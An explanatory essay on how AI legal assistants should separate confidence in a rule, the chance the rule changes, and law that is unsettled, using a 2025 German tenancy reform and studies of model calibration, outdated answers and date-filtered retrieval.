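# Uncertain Answers and Changeable Rules in AI Legal and Policy Information

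## What it means for a rule to be known, settled and stable

AI assistants, meaning chatbots and research tools built on large language models, now answer many questions about law and public policy. In a Thomson Reuters survey, the use of such tools in legal practice rose from 14% in 2024 to 26% in 2025. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), a study of how language models handle amended German statutes, cites these figures.

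People who ask about a rule usually mean to act on the answer, often weeks or years later. The assistant may be wrong about the rule when it answers, or a correct answer may become outdated because a legislature, agency or court changes the rule before the user acts. Whether assistants should report these risks separately depends first on whether the risks are separate, and a small change to German tenancy law suggests that they are.

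### The tenant's objection

A German tenant who receives a valid notice of termination can object and demand that the tenancy continue if moving out would be a hardship that the landlord's legitimate interests do not justify. When the notice letter mentions this right, the tenant has to object at least two months before the notice period ends, as the legal publisher Haufe explains. If the objection arrives later, the landlord can refuse to continue the tenancy for that reason alone.

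Until the end of 2024, section 574b of the Civil Code also required the tenant to object in writing. In German law that means a document the sender has signed by hand, so an email did not count. The law firm Loschelder (2024) explains the requirement in a note on the reform that ended it.

The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, passed that reform, the Fourth Bureaucracy Relief Act, on 26 September 2024. The upper house consented on 18 October (Bundesrat, *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz*, 2024), and the official gazette published the 35-page act on 29 October. A one-line change to section 574b replaces the word "written" with "in text form" (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz*, 2024). Text form is any legible declaration on a durable medium that names the person making it, so an email is enough. Weidt (2025), in a paper on the German Tenants' Association's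 website, lists the change alongside new rules on commercial leases and on a tenant's right to inspect receipts.

Most of the act, including this line, took effect on the first day of the quarter after publication, which was 1 January 2025. If the act had been published after New Year, the old rule would have lasted until April, but once it was published, the date was fixed. For the 64 days from 29 October to 31 December, "you must object in a signed letter" was the correct answer, and anyone could confirm it in the Civil Code, but the rule was about to expire. Writing in November about a similar written-form rule for employment terms, Loschelder conveyed this with one bracketed word, calling the rule "derzeit (noch)" valid, or "currently (still)" valid.

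A tenant whose notice period ran to 31 May 2025 might have asked an assistant on 15 November 2024 what form an objection had to take. The deadline for objecting was 31 March. An objection on 10 December had to be a signed letter, but in February an email would also do. The correct answer on 15 November was the same in either case, but how long it stayed useful depended on when the tenant planned to object.

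This tenant would have lost little by trusting the old answer too long, because a signed letter also satisfies text form. A landlord who did the same had more to lose. In a test question by Prior and colleagues, a tenant receives notice on 10 February 2025 and objects by email on 20 February, and the landlord rejects the objection because no hand-signed letter arrived. The landlord would have been right two months earlier, but by February the objection was valid.

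### Confidence, unsettled law and volatility

This section distinguishes four terms. *Confidence* is the probability an assistant gives, in words or numbers, that its answer is correct on the date it answers. The law on a question is *unsettled* when the legal materials in force support more than one answer and no competent authority has decided the question. *Volatility* is how likely a rule now in force is to change within a stated period. An *outdated answer* was correct under an earlier version of the rule but is wrong for the date the question asks about.

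Confidence, settledness and volatility vary independently. One rule in the same German act was both known and volatile. Until the end of 2024, the VAT Act required businesses to keep invoices for ten years, and an owner who asked in November 2024 could get that answer with near certainty. In January the period fell to eight years, and for most businesses the new period also covered old invoices whose ten years had not yet run out. The owner's question was about the future from the start, because the answer determines what to do with an invoice years later.

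The pardon clause of the US Constitution is the reverse case. Its wording has not changed since the eighteenth century and very probably won't for decades, but no court has decided whether a president may use it to pardon himself. An assistant can be highly confident here too, but only that the question is open.

An assistant may also be unsure of a rule that the law states clearly. German farm leases that began before 2025 kept the old written-form requirement until 1 July 2026, unless the parties amended the lease after the start of 2025. Few texts discuss this, so a model might reasonably have given its answer a probability of one half, even though Article 15 in the Bundesgesetzblatt set out the rule in two sentences.

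Whether an answer is outdated depends on the date in the question, so the newest rule is not always the right one. Prior and colleagues give the example of a police officer who orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver on 3 March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. German law has let the police order such samples themselves only since 24 August 2017, so the order was unlawful, and a model that applies the current text gets the case wrong.

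### Why a rule can change when nobody was mistaken

Section 574b changed without anyone having misread it, whereas if chemists revise the published melting point of a metal, someone measured it badly before. Two philosophers explain this difference, one starting from legal systems and the other from language.

In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, H. L. A. Hart (1961) imagines a community that has rules of conduct but no legislature, courts or officials. When its members disagree about what a rule is, they have no authoritative text or person to consult. Hart calls this defect uncertainty. They also cannot change a rule deliberately. Their rules change only through a slow process in which habits become duties, and duties lapse as people stop objecting to breaches. Hart calls this separate defect the static character of the rules.

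Legal systems address uncertainty with a "rule of recognition", which specifies what marks something as a rule of the group, for instance that parliament enacted it. They address stasis with "rules of change", which give a person or body the power to introduce new rules and eliminate old ones. Hart points out that the two are closely linked. Where there is a legislature, people recognise rules partly by its enactments, and an official copy is usually enough proof. But recognising a rule and changing it remain separate matters. In November 2024, for example, the official gazette proved that parliament had used its power of change, while German courts still had to recognise the old wording as law.

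On this account, the ability to repair rules deliberately is valuable, but a society that has it must also accept that its rules may change, sometimes at short notice.

Hart also objects to theories that treat statements of obligation as predictions. An observer who watches a traffic signal can learn to predict that cars will stop when it turns red, but the drivers treat red as a reason to stop. "You must sign the letter" differs from "parliament will probably drop the signature requirement by spring" in the same way. The first applies a rule to a person's case, and the second predicts what lawmakers will do. A speaker can be sure of both without contradiction, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the other.

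John Searle, in *Human Social Reality and Language*, reaches a similar conclusion through a theory of what people do with words. An ordinary statement describes a reality that exists independently of it, and is true or false depending on whether it matches that reality. A declaration instead makes something the case by representing it as being the case, as when a chair adjourns a meeting by saying "the meeting is adjourned". Searle argues that declarations create and maintain all institutional facts, including money, property and marriage, and that these facts typically take the form "X counts as Y in context C".

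Section 574b fits the pattern. An email that names its sender (X) has counted as a formally valid objection (Y) in German residential tenancy law since 1 January 2025 (C). The line in the act that changed the wording was a declaration. An assistant's answer about the form of the objection is an ordinary statement, so it has to match what the declarations in force have made true. The old answer became wrong on 1 January because parliament had changed the rule it described.

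Many natural facts, such as a glacier's length, also change, and an old measurement of a glacier was not an error either. Rules differ because someone with the authority to change them does so by an official act, often announced in advance. An assistant can look for records of that act, such as votes, drafts and publication dates.

It is harder to tell whether a rule has changed when the change comes from a court ruling rather than a new statute. A court that departs from an earlier reading of a statute often presents the new reading as what the statute meant all along. It is then arguable whether an answer based on the earlier reading became outdated or was wrong from the beginning, though the practical result is much the same for someone who relied on it.

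### Lack of knowledge and chance

Statisticians commonly divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more information reduces it. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance, as with the next roll of a fair die, and studying it beforehand cannot remove it.

Doubt about what a rule says today is mostly epistemic, since the statute book will usually resolve it. Volatility, the chance that a rule will change, often looks aleatory at first but becomes epistemic once the coming change is public. A tenant reading the Civil Code in 2020 could not have learned how the Bundestag would vote in 2024. After 29 October 2024 the coming change was public, so an assistant unaware of it was missing a fact that anyone could look up.

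Unsettled law does not fit neatly into either kind. Nanda, Marcos and Schutz Veiga argue in *When AI Should Refuse to Decide* that when overlapping treaties impose incompatible obligations, the indeterminacy lies in the legal regime itself, so better training data could not resolve it.

### Putting the two probabilities together

A user who will rely on an answer for some time needs it to be right now and to stay right. Let *p* be the assistant's confidence, assuming for the moment that the figure is a sound one. The *horizon*, *h*, is the period over which the user will depend on the answer. The *survival probability*, *S(h)*, is the probability that a rule in force today is still unchanged at the end of that horizon; volatility over the same period is 1 − *S(h)*. Then:

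**chance that the answer holds now and throughout the horizon = *p* × *S(h)***

For the German tenant in mid-November 2024, *p* could be close to 1. *S(h)* was close to 1 for a horizon of three weeks and close to 0 for a horizon of three months, because the old wording would lapse at New Year unless parliament passed another act first. Few rules have such a clear expiry date, so *S(h)* usually has to be estimated from weaker evidence, such as pending bills or past rates of amendment.

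In the formula, "unchanged" should refer to substance, since renumbering a paragraph does not mislead readers. Prior and colleagues use a workable test, under which a change counts if it alters rights, obligations, requirements, deadlines, thresholds, percentages, amounts or jurisdictions. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that a rule is equally likely to stay unchanged whether or not the assistant has described it correctly. This is only roughly true, because models are more likely to be wrong about rules that legislatures often rewrite, and those rules are also the most likely to change again.

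The product also treats an answer as a failure if it is wrong when given but becomes right later. An assistant that said in November 2024 that an email was enough would have been correct by January. That answer should still get no credit, since a tenant who emailed an objection in December would not have met the legal form requirement.

Two users can get answers with the same overall chance of holding. An employer asks about a rule that a bill before parliament would repeal. The assistant's answer is very likely correct now (*p* = 0.97), but the bill has an even chance of passing before the employer acts (*S(h)* = 0.50). A farmer asks about an obscure rule that lawmakers have left alone for decades (*S(h)* = 0.97), but the assistant's answer is as likely to be wrong as right (*p* = 0.50). The product is 0.485 in both cases.

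| | Right now and stays right | Right now, then the rule changes | Wrong now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer (*p* = 0.97, *S(h)* = 0.50) | 48.5% | 48.5% | 3% |
| Farmer (*p* = 0.50, *S(h)* = 0.97) | 48.5% | 1.5% | 50% |

If an assistant told each of them it was "about 49% sure", the figure would be correct, but neither would know what to do next. The farmer should check the source today. If the text gives a clear answer, the chance that the farmer's answer holds over the whole horizon rises from 0.485 to 0.97. The same check would barely help the employer, because certainty about the present rule raises the chance only from 0.485 to 0.50. The employer needs to follow the bill and check the rule again just before acting on it.

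## How often models get today's rule wrong without knowing it

The formula for the chance that an answer holds assumes that the assistant's confidence, *p*, is accurate, so that answers given at 90% confidence turn out correct about nine times in ten. Researchers call this match between stated confidence and the share of correct answers *calibration*. A farmer who is told an answer is 50% likely to be correct will probably look the rule up, but probably won't if told 95%.

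### Where a confidence figure comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence figure from a model is to ask for one. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. On multiple-choice questions, the models rated every option, and the researchers rescaled any ratings that did not add up to 1. The model generates its rating as text, and the number tends to be rounded, as people's estimates are. On one test, 91% of the ratings from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%.

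Developers can also get a confidence figure from the probabilities a model computes as it writes. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. If the answer is a single letter, the developer takes the probabilities of A, B, C and D at that step and rescales them to sum to 1. This works badly when the model writes out its reasoning first, because once it has written that the answer should be C, the letter C is almost certain to follow, however weak the reasoning was. Michael and colleagues met this problem when they compared token probabilities with stated confidence figures on GPT-4o and two Llama models. The token probabilities tended to be higher, and the stated figures were slightly better calibrated.

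A third method is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks its words, and count the answers that agree. If seven out of ten match, the confidence is 0.7. This doesn't require access to the model's internals. But a model that has learned only the old version of a rule may well repeat it all ten times, which would give an outdated answer a confidence of 1.0.

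### Scoring calibration

The usual score is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. Michael and colleagues sort answers into ten equal bands of confidence, plus one band for answers given at exactly 100%. In each band they take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers. They then average the gaps, so that a band with more answers counts for more:

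**expected calibration error = sum over bands of (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|**

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions about tenancy law and its figures fall into three bands.

| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
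| 0.55 | 20 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.020 |

The last column adds up to an expected calibration error of 0.11, where zero is perfect. This score doesn't show the direction of each gap, so researchers often also report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus overall accuracy. Here that is 0.81 − 0.74 = 0.07. It is smaller than 0.11 because the assistant was underconfident in the lowest band, which offsets part of its overconfidence in other bands.

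To be useful, confidence figures must be well calibrated and also higher on the right answers than on the wrong ones. If the assistant had attached 74% to all 100 answers, its calibration error would be zero, but a tenant could not tell which answers to check.

Across all their tests, Michael and colleagues found average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%. The gap depended heavily on difficulty. In one test, the models were told a person's sex and an age the person had already reached. They guessed the age at which the person would die and estimated the probability that the guess was close. When the guess had to be within one year of the actual age at death, average confidence was 34% and the true probability about 10%. When it had to be within twenty years, confidence was 81% and the true probability 92%. Confidence rose as the task got easier, but much less than it should have. Models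 that reason before answering were much better calibrated on this test, with an average calibration error of 0.037 against 0.150 for the others.

None of these tests asked about legal rules, and all eleven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, have newer successors, so the nine-point gap doesn't show how a current assistant would handle a tenancy question. The link between difficulty and overconfidence is more worrying for law, because questions about obscure or recently amended rules are hard for models. If the pattern carries over, models' confidence is most inflated on those questions.

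Michael and colleagues also left out 54 responses in which a model wrote something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had not set a rule for scoring such wording. A verbal hedge may be honest, but nobody can check its calibration until someone decides what probability it stands for.

### Confidence in wrong legal answers

Dahl and colleagues (2024) reported that general-purpose models hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries and could not always predict when they would. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieve legal documents and have a model write an answer from them. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of more than 200 queries. In one such answer, Lexis+ AI applied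 the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

Those rates are for older products, but wrong citations still reach the courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that a public tracker had listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 matters, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

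Demir tested whether models notice when the right authority is missing. The questions came from CaseHOLD, a dataset of excerpts from US court opinions. Each excerpt cites an earlier case but leaves out the court's description of what that case decided, called the holding. The model picks the missing holding from five candidates. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and made it the correct answer in 1,670 of the 5,314 items by replacing the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

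In a pilot on 1,000 items, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had to give its confidence along with each answer. When the list contained no correct holding, it still picked a holding 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91. Its expected calibration error was 0.29. Two "decision models", which return only a probability for each option, had errors of 0.07 and 0.08 on the same items.

GPT-6 Luna's confidence figures were somewhat informative, since discarding every answer below 90% removed many of the wrong ones. But Demir needed items with known answers to find that cut-off. An ordinary user has no such items and would be unlikely to guess that an answer marked "85%" should be discarded.

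The main study asked models for answers without asking for their confidence, because people normally use them that way. In this setup, GPT-6 Luna picked a holding in 67% of the items that had no correct one. Across six generative models, this rate ranged from 38% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86% for the much older GPT-4o-mini. The rate for Jev, the most cautious decision model, was 30%, but Jev also declined to answer 26% of the items that did have a correct holding. No generative model declined more than 8% of those items.

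Two further results suggest that developers can reduce the problem. Demir accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only when a decision model chose the same option, which cut wrong citations from 18.4% of items to 9.4%. But the share of items sent to a person for review even though the correct holding was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Demir also trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate Jev's probabilities, which cut its calibration error from 0.504 to 0.025. The model still got more than a third of the items wrong, but its probabilities had become a usable guide to which answers needed checking.

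These results come from multiple-choice questions on US case law, with the models set to reason very little. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) used a setting closer to ordinary life. In early 2026 they gave 60 short cases on Indian contract law to three consumer services: ChatGPT running GPT-5.2, Perplexity's free search assistant, and Meta AI inside WhatsApp. For each case, the service had to give a verdict, a statutory authority and a confidence score from 1 to 10. They then measured the share of all cases in which the verdict was wrong and the score was 9 or 10.

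| | Wrong verdicts | Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 | High-confidence error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 7 of 60 | 4 | 6.7% |
| Perplexity | 14 of 60 | 9 | 15.0% |
| Meta AI | 19 of 60 | 19 | 31.7% |

The rates reflect both how often a service errs and how confident it is when it does. The confidence is easier to see in the wrong verdicts alone, where 32 of 40 came with a score of 9 or 10, including all of Meta AI's. A Meta AI user who checked only answers scored below 9 would have caught none of the errors.

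The instructions probably raised the scores, because they told each service to act as a senior jurist equivalent to a Supreme Court justice and to deliver a definitive verdict. John and colleagues acknowledge that the rate is not a formal estimate of calibration.

They also argue that the services relied on old precedents after parliament had changed the law. Ten of the cases concerned a 2018 reform that made courts more willing to order a party to perform a contract. The three services' accuracy was lowest on these cases, at 70%, 60% and 50%, compared with 80%, 70% and 60% on the ten cases about damages and contract terms, which were meant as a control. The difference is one case per service, which is too small to attribute to the reform. One error plainly did not come from old precedents, because Perplexity gave a "7-day cure period" that exists in no version of the law. The amended act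 requires 30 days' written notice before a buyer hires someone else at the seller's expense.

### Rules that changed after training

A model learns from text collected up to its *training cutoff*, so its training data lacks later amendments. Prior and colleagues produced 115 questions to test models on such amendments. They took sections of German codes that had changed after 1 November 2024 and used a language model to draft short cases whose answers depended on the change. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer checked the drafts for the whole benchmark, including these, and rejected more than half.

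Without help, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome in 40% of the cases. Many of the questions ask only whether something was lawful or valid, so random guessing would do slightly better. The model may have scored below chance because it often applied the old rule correctly and so reached the wrong outcome. None of the 115 answers had fully correct legal reasoning.

The instructions included a fixed sentence for the model to return if it lacked enough information. ChatGPT-5.1 never used it, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 used it 22 times and reached the right outcome in 24% of cases. Prior and colleagues conclude that the models mostly applied superseded provisions with confidence. They did not ask the models for confidence figures, so the evidence for that confidence is the small number of refusals.

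Both models are old now, and a newer one may well have learned the German amendments of 2025. But it also has a training cutoff, so it has the same gap for laws changed after that date.

The answer to every question in this set depended on an amendment, so the results can't show how much of a model's ordinary error comes from outdated rules. Nicolaysen (2026) measured that directly in *norregel*, a benchmark that asks for single figures in Norwegian law on a stated date, such as a tax rate, an age limit or an amount in kroner. Nicolaysen used each provision's dated history to distinguish answers that used to be right from those that matched no earlier value. The table gives the results for four of Anthropic's Claude models on 880 questions, from two rounds of testing in October 2026.

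| | Correct | Outdated | Wrong in another way | No readable figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 46.7% | 6.5% | 46.4% | 0.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 40.2% | 6.5% | 40.9% | 12.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 45.1% | 8.8% | 37.3% | 8.9% |
| Opus 4.6 | 43.9% | 11.2% | 44.4% | 0.5% |

Opus 5.5 was the newest model in its line at the time. Anthropic had already replaced the other three with later versions.

For Opus 5.5, only about one wrong answer in eight was outdated. Most of the rest, 359 of 408, matched no value in the provision's recorded history. A few of these may have applied before the record begins, so the number that never applied could be somewhat lower. Exact amounts are also a hard test, as the model got 71% of percentages right but only 33% of kroner amounts. Even so, an assistant that only warned "the law may have changed since my training" would have given the wrong reason for most of these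 errors.

Nicolaysen found that models gave more outdated answers for figures that changed after their cutoff, but does not regard the effect as robust. In the main test, which pooled five models, the outdated share was 17.8 percentage points higher after the cutoff. However, provisions with recent changes also tend to have more past values, so a random guess is more likely to match one of them. When Nicolaysen counted only matches with the most recent differing value, the gap shrank to 3.9 points, with an interval from −3.6 to 12.7. This result doesn't contradict Prior and colleagues, who chose cases in which the old rule gives the wrong result, but it leaves the size of the cutoff effect on ordinary questions unknown.

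The same data hint at whether models recognise the limits of what they have learned. Anthropic gives August 2025 as the cutoff for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Among the questions where an outdated answer was possible, 36 concerned figures that took effect after that month. Opus 4.5 gave no readable figure for 30 of these, compared with only 39 of the 531 questions about earlier figures. Some of those 30 may have been badly formatted answers rather than refusals, but the difference is still striking. Opus 4.6, the next version, gave a figure for 35 of the 36.

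### New rules applied to old facts

Once a model has learned an amendment, it often makes the opposite error and applies the new rule to events that the old one still governs. As with the 2017 blood sample, a court deciding a dispute in 2023 about a guarantee given in 2016 may have to apply a statute that the legislature has since replaced.

*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, so some judgments apply the code and others the earlier law. The researchers gave nine models the facts and the plaintiff's claims, asked which provisions governed, and compared the answers with the provisions the court cited. A provision counted as a match only if the model also picked the right version. The score is the number of matches divided by the number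 of provisions that either the model or the court named.

In samples from these judgments, every model scored above 0.70 when the new code governed and below 0.25 when the old law did. Depending on the model, applying the new code to a case under the old law accounted for 69% to 94% of errors, and the reverse mistake for no more than 14%.

Ignorance of the old law doesn't seem to be the cause. The same models could tell whether a provision's text came from the code or an earlier statute with 88% to 100% accuracy, and they correctly answered more than 80% of abstract questions about which law applies when. A short reminder to consider when events took place and whether the new law applies retroactively raised the scores sharply. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from about 0.14 to about 0.49 on old-law cases, though Claude Opus 4.6 only reached about 0.11.

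Huang and colleagues also ran four models on their own machines and measured how widely each model spread its probability over possible next words when discussing which version of the law applied. With the reminder, both accuracy and this measure of uncertainty rose, so the models had been least uncertain about the version when they were most often wrong about it. Under a fuller reminder, one Qwen model's accuracy on old-law cases rose from 0.02 to 0.45, while its uncertainty rose from 0.315 to 0.462. Uncertainty about the next word does not, however, give the probability that the final answer is right.

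Models show the same tilt on Korean law. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) gave models a summary of a judgment and a description of a later change in the law, then asked when such a judgment would have been possible. All seven model configurations did worse when the earlier rule governed. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 scored 5% on those questions and 60% on questions under the newer rule. With slightly more reasoning, it scored 43% and 75%. The questions described the change, so missing information about it can't explain the gap.

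Models sometimes struggle to name the version of a law at all. In *LexKairos*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked eight models which version of a Chinese statute was in force on a given date. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 61% on 452 questions. In about 85% of the errors, the model had the right statute but the version label was wrong or missing. Extra reasoning changed the kind of error more than the number of errors. When GPT-5.4 reasoned first, it left out fewer labels but invented more. An invented label is arguably worse for readers, because "2017 Amendment" after a statute's name makes it look as if someone checked.

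Most of the models in these three studies also have successors, which may do better. The reminder experiment suggests that developers can get part of that improvement without a new model by putting such a reminder in an assistant's standing instructions.

### Retrieving the version in force

The more thorough remedy is to give the model the text that applied on the relevant date, which lawyers call the *as-of date*, instead of relying on what the model has learned. Prior and colleagues built a system that does this using a private database of past and present German federal statutes. In another of their test questions, an auditor carelessly approves false accounts on 10 March 2020, and the company loses €1.2 million. The Commercial Code then limited the auditor's liability to €1 million, but the limit is now €1.5 million.

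1. A small program finds the date in the question, 10 March 2020.
2. The model names the statute that the question falls under, here the Commercial Code.
3. The system removes every version of a section that was not in force on that date. The text with the €1.5 million limit disappears, and the text with the €1 million limit stays.
4. The system picks the relevant sections from what is left. In one variant it converts the question and the passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and takes the six closest passages. In the other, the model reads the statute's table of contents and chooses.
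5. The model receives the full text of those sections and answers from it. The company can recover €1 million.

The two variants performed about equally well. Removing the date filter for some of the questions reduced accuracy substantially, so the filter matters more than the search method. The next table compares the first variant with unaided answers and ordinary web search on the 115 questions about recent amendments.

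| | Unaided | Web search | Version in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, right outcome | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| ChatGPT-5.1, fully correct reasoning | 0% | 3% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, right outcome | 24% | 63% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, fully correct reasoning | 0% | 17% | 51% |

Web search helped ChatGPT-5.1 surprisingly little, although the new wording was presumably online. The model decided whether to search and what to search for. On questions that called for an older version of the law, scores with web search were 0.20 to 0.24 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, for cases before late October 2014 than for later ones, probably because search engines favour current pages. ChatGPT-5.2 did no better on single-section questions of this kind with web search (47%) than without it (50%), but reached 73% with the date filter.

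Even when the model had the right version of the law, half of its answers fell short of fully correct reasoning. The system also depends on the date in the question, and Prior and colleagues wrote their questions to include the legally decisive one. A real dispute may involve several dates, such as the signing of a guarantee, the default and the lawsuit, and someone has to decide which is decisive. Huang and colleagues make this objection to date-filtered retrieval in general, and their old-law results give a fair idea of how often a model would choose the wrong date.

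Retrieval with the right date can bring *p* close to 1, but only for the as-of date. It doesn't help with the survival probability, because a statute's current text rarely mentions its next amendment. In November 2024 such a system would have correctly told the German tenant to sign a letter. If its database already held the wording due to take effect in January, the date filter would have excluded it as not yet in force.

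## Questions to which the law gives no settled answer

An assistant can retrieve the right text for the right date and still find no answer in it. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, a US contractor had installed an in-ground trampoline, and the dispute over insurance cover depended on whether that work was "landscaping". Both sides had read the same policy but disagreed about how it applied to trampolines.

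### How a question comes to be open

Loose wording is the most familiar reason the law gives no settled answer. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, distinguish ambiguous words, which have several distinct meanings, from vague words, which have one meaning with no clear boundary. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, while "tall" is vague because nobody can name the height at which a person becomes tall. Hart called such language "open-textured" and gave the example of an ordinance that bans vehicles from a park, which leaves people to argue about whether it covers roller skates and toy cars. Drafters often choose loose words on purpose. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, point out that such wording lets a rule fit circumstances nobody foresaw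 and lets politicians who share a goal postpone disagreements about the details.

Courts can also disagree. Two of the thirteen federal courts of appeals in the United States may read the same federal statute differently, and each court's reading binds the courts below it. A question can therefore have one settled answer in Boston, the opposite answer in Dallas, and none in Denver. The Supreme Court's Rule 10 lists such conflicts among the reasons for taking a case, but the Court takes few cases.

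Overlapping treaties or statutes may impose different duties on the same activity without specifying which prevails. Some questions, such as whether a president can self-pardon, remain open because no court has ruled on them. Courts sometimes leave such questions open deliberately by deciding a case on narrow grounds or dismissing it as premature.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of what share of legal questions has no settled answer. According to *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026), judges tend to report that only a small minority of their cases are hard, whereas economic models of settlement predict that most cases reaching trial are hard, because parties with an easy case should settle first. Counting dissents doesn't resolve the disagreement, and the evidence comes from appeal courts. People who ask an assistant about a notice period mostly have easier questions than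 those courts hear.

### Why more data does not close the question

*The Order of Physical Law* (2025) explains that some legal doubt remains even for a person who knows every relevant fact and all the applicable law. A court's ruling removes that doubt by making one reading binding. Training data collected before the ruling could not have contained the answer, because the answer did not exist yet.

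More data can still help a model recognise that a question is open, for instance by including conflicting rulings from two courts. Past rulings can also support a forecast of what a court would decide. But "a court would probably side with the insurer" differs from "the policy doesn't cover trampolines", even if the assistant gives both a 70% probability, because the second implies that the question already has a settled answer.

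A legal question can be open even when the rule is not about to change, as with whether a US president can pardon himself. US free-speech law has had first an unsettled question and then a change of rule. For much of the twentieth century the government could punish speech that created a "clear and present danger". *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) observes that this test means nothing without a sense of what such a danger is, and lawyers argued about that for as long as the test lasted. In 1969 the Supreme Court replaced it in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* with a test of "imminent lawless action", which lawyers also have to interpret.

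Checking again just before acting is the remedy for a volatile rule, but it helps with an open question only if an authority has ruled in the meantime. The user can instead choose a course that is lawful under every plausible reading of the law, ask the authority for a ruling, or knowingly take the risk.

### Three kinds of output

Nanda and colleagues propose that a legal assistant should be able to do more than answer questions. In their example, a research consortium uses an Indigenous community's traditional knowledge to collect marine genetic resources (genetic material from sea life), some inside a coastal state's waters and some beyond any state's jurisdiction. The consortium deposits the genetic sequence data in open repositories, and a company later uses the data to develop a product. The legal question is who has to share the benefits, and with whom.

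Three treaties are relevant here: the Convention on Biological Diversity, its Nagoya Protocol, and the BBNJ Agreement, which governs areas beyond national jurisdiction.

1. Experts record each treaty provision as a legal relation between two actors. They use eight categories from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, including duty, claim-right, liberty and power. Article 14(3) of the BBNJ Agreement, for example, becomes a duty that the treaty's parties owe to stakeholders.
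2. The system retrieves the provisions relevant to the user's question.
3. It compares them, looking for an actor with duties under several treaties, for duties that clash, and for matters that no treaty addresses.
4. It then chooses an output for each part of the question.

| Output | When the system gives it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| A determinate answer | The provisions clearly support one conclusion | States must notify a central clearing house before collection, and must ensure that the resources and data go into public repositories |
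| Competing obligations, side by side | Different treaties require different things of the same actor for the same activity | The Nagoya Protocol requires benefit-sharing with the community, but not for knowledge about resources from beyond national jurisdiction. The BBNJ Agreement covers those areas and leaves its relation to the Nagoya rules unresolved |
| An admission that provisions may be missing | The search may have been incomplete | The system lists what it found as a partial set and flags any cross-reference it could not follow |

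The experiment behind the proposal tested only the second step. Four language models searched 377 provisions for those relevant to 15 questions. The best model found 53% of the relevant provisions (its recall), and 77% of the provisions it returned were relevant (its precision). At those rates, if twenty provisions applied to a case, the model would find about eleven of them, miss about nine, and return about three irrelevant ones.

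Such misses could lead a system to choose wrongly between the first two outputs. A system that finds only one of two conflicting provisions would miss the conflict and give a determinate answer. If misses were random, a model with a recall of 0.53 would find both provisions only 28% of the time (0.53 × 0.53). The true figure may be lower, because the models mainly missed benefit-sharing duties with overlapping conditions, which is where the treaties interact most.

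Nanda and colleagues did not test whether a model can choose the right output or whether a user would understand it. They also acknowledge that a working system cannot measure its own recall, because that requires an expert's list of correct provisions. They propose presenting every result as possibly incomplete, but a warning on every answer can't show the user which answers are most likely to be incomplete. The comparison step detects conflicts between provisions but not vague wording within one, so in the trampoline example it would find a single clause and no conflict.

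### One reading presented as the answer

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term *ambiguity collapse* for cases where a model picks one of several legitimate readings of a term, bypassing the people who would normally debate its meaning. Their legal example is *Snell*, in which Judge Kevin Newsom wrote a separate opinion describing how he asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". ChatGPT answered that installing a trampoline can be part of landscaping, but it gave the opposite answer under other prompts.

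Using a model this way assumes that one correct meaning exists and that the model can supply it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues dispute the first assumption, though critics usually focus on the second. "Landscaping" may mean improving how land looks, maintaining plants or altering the ground. A judge would ordinarily compare these meanings and justify a choice in public, where others can contest it. A chatbot's "yes" hides the alternatives and the fact that the case is borderline. An automated tax assistant run by the US Internal Revenue Service has a similar defect, because users must answer yes or no to whether an expense was "necessary". A taxpayer may rely on the result and later learn that courts disagree.

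The paper makes a conceptual argument and does not estimate how often this happens. It also concedes that a model often has to pick a meaning to be useful at all.

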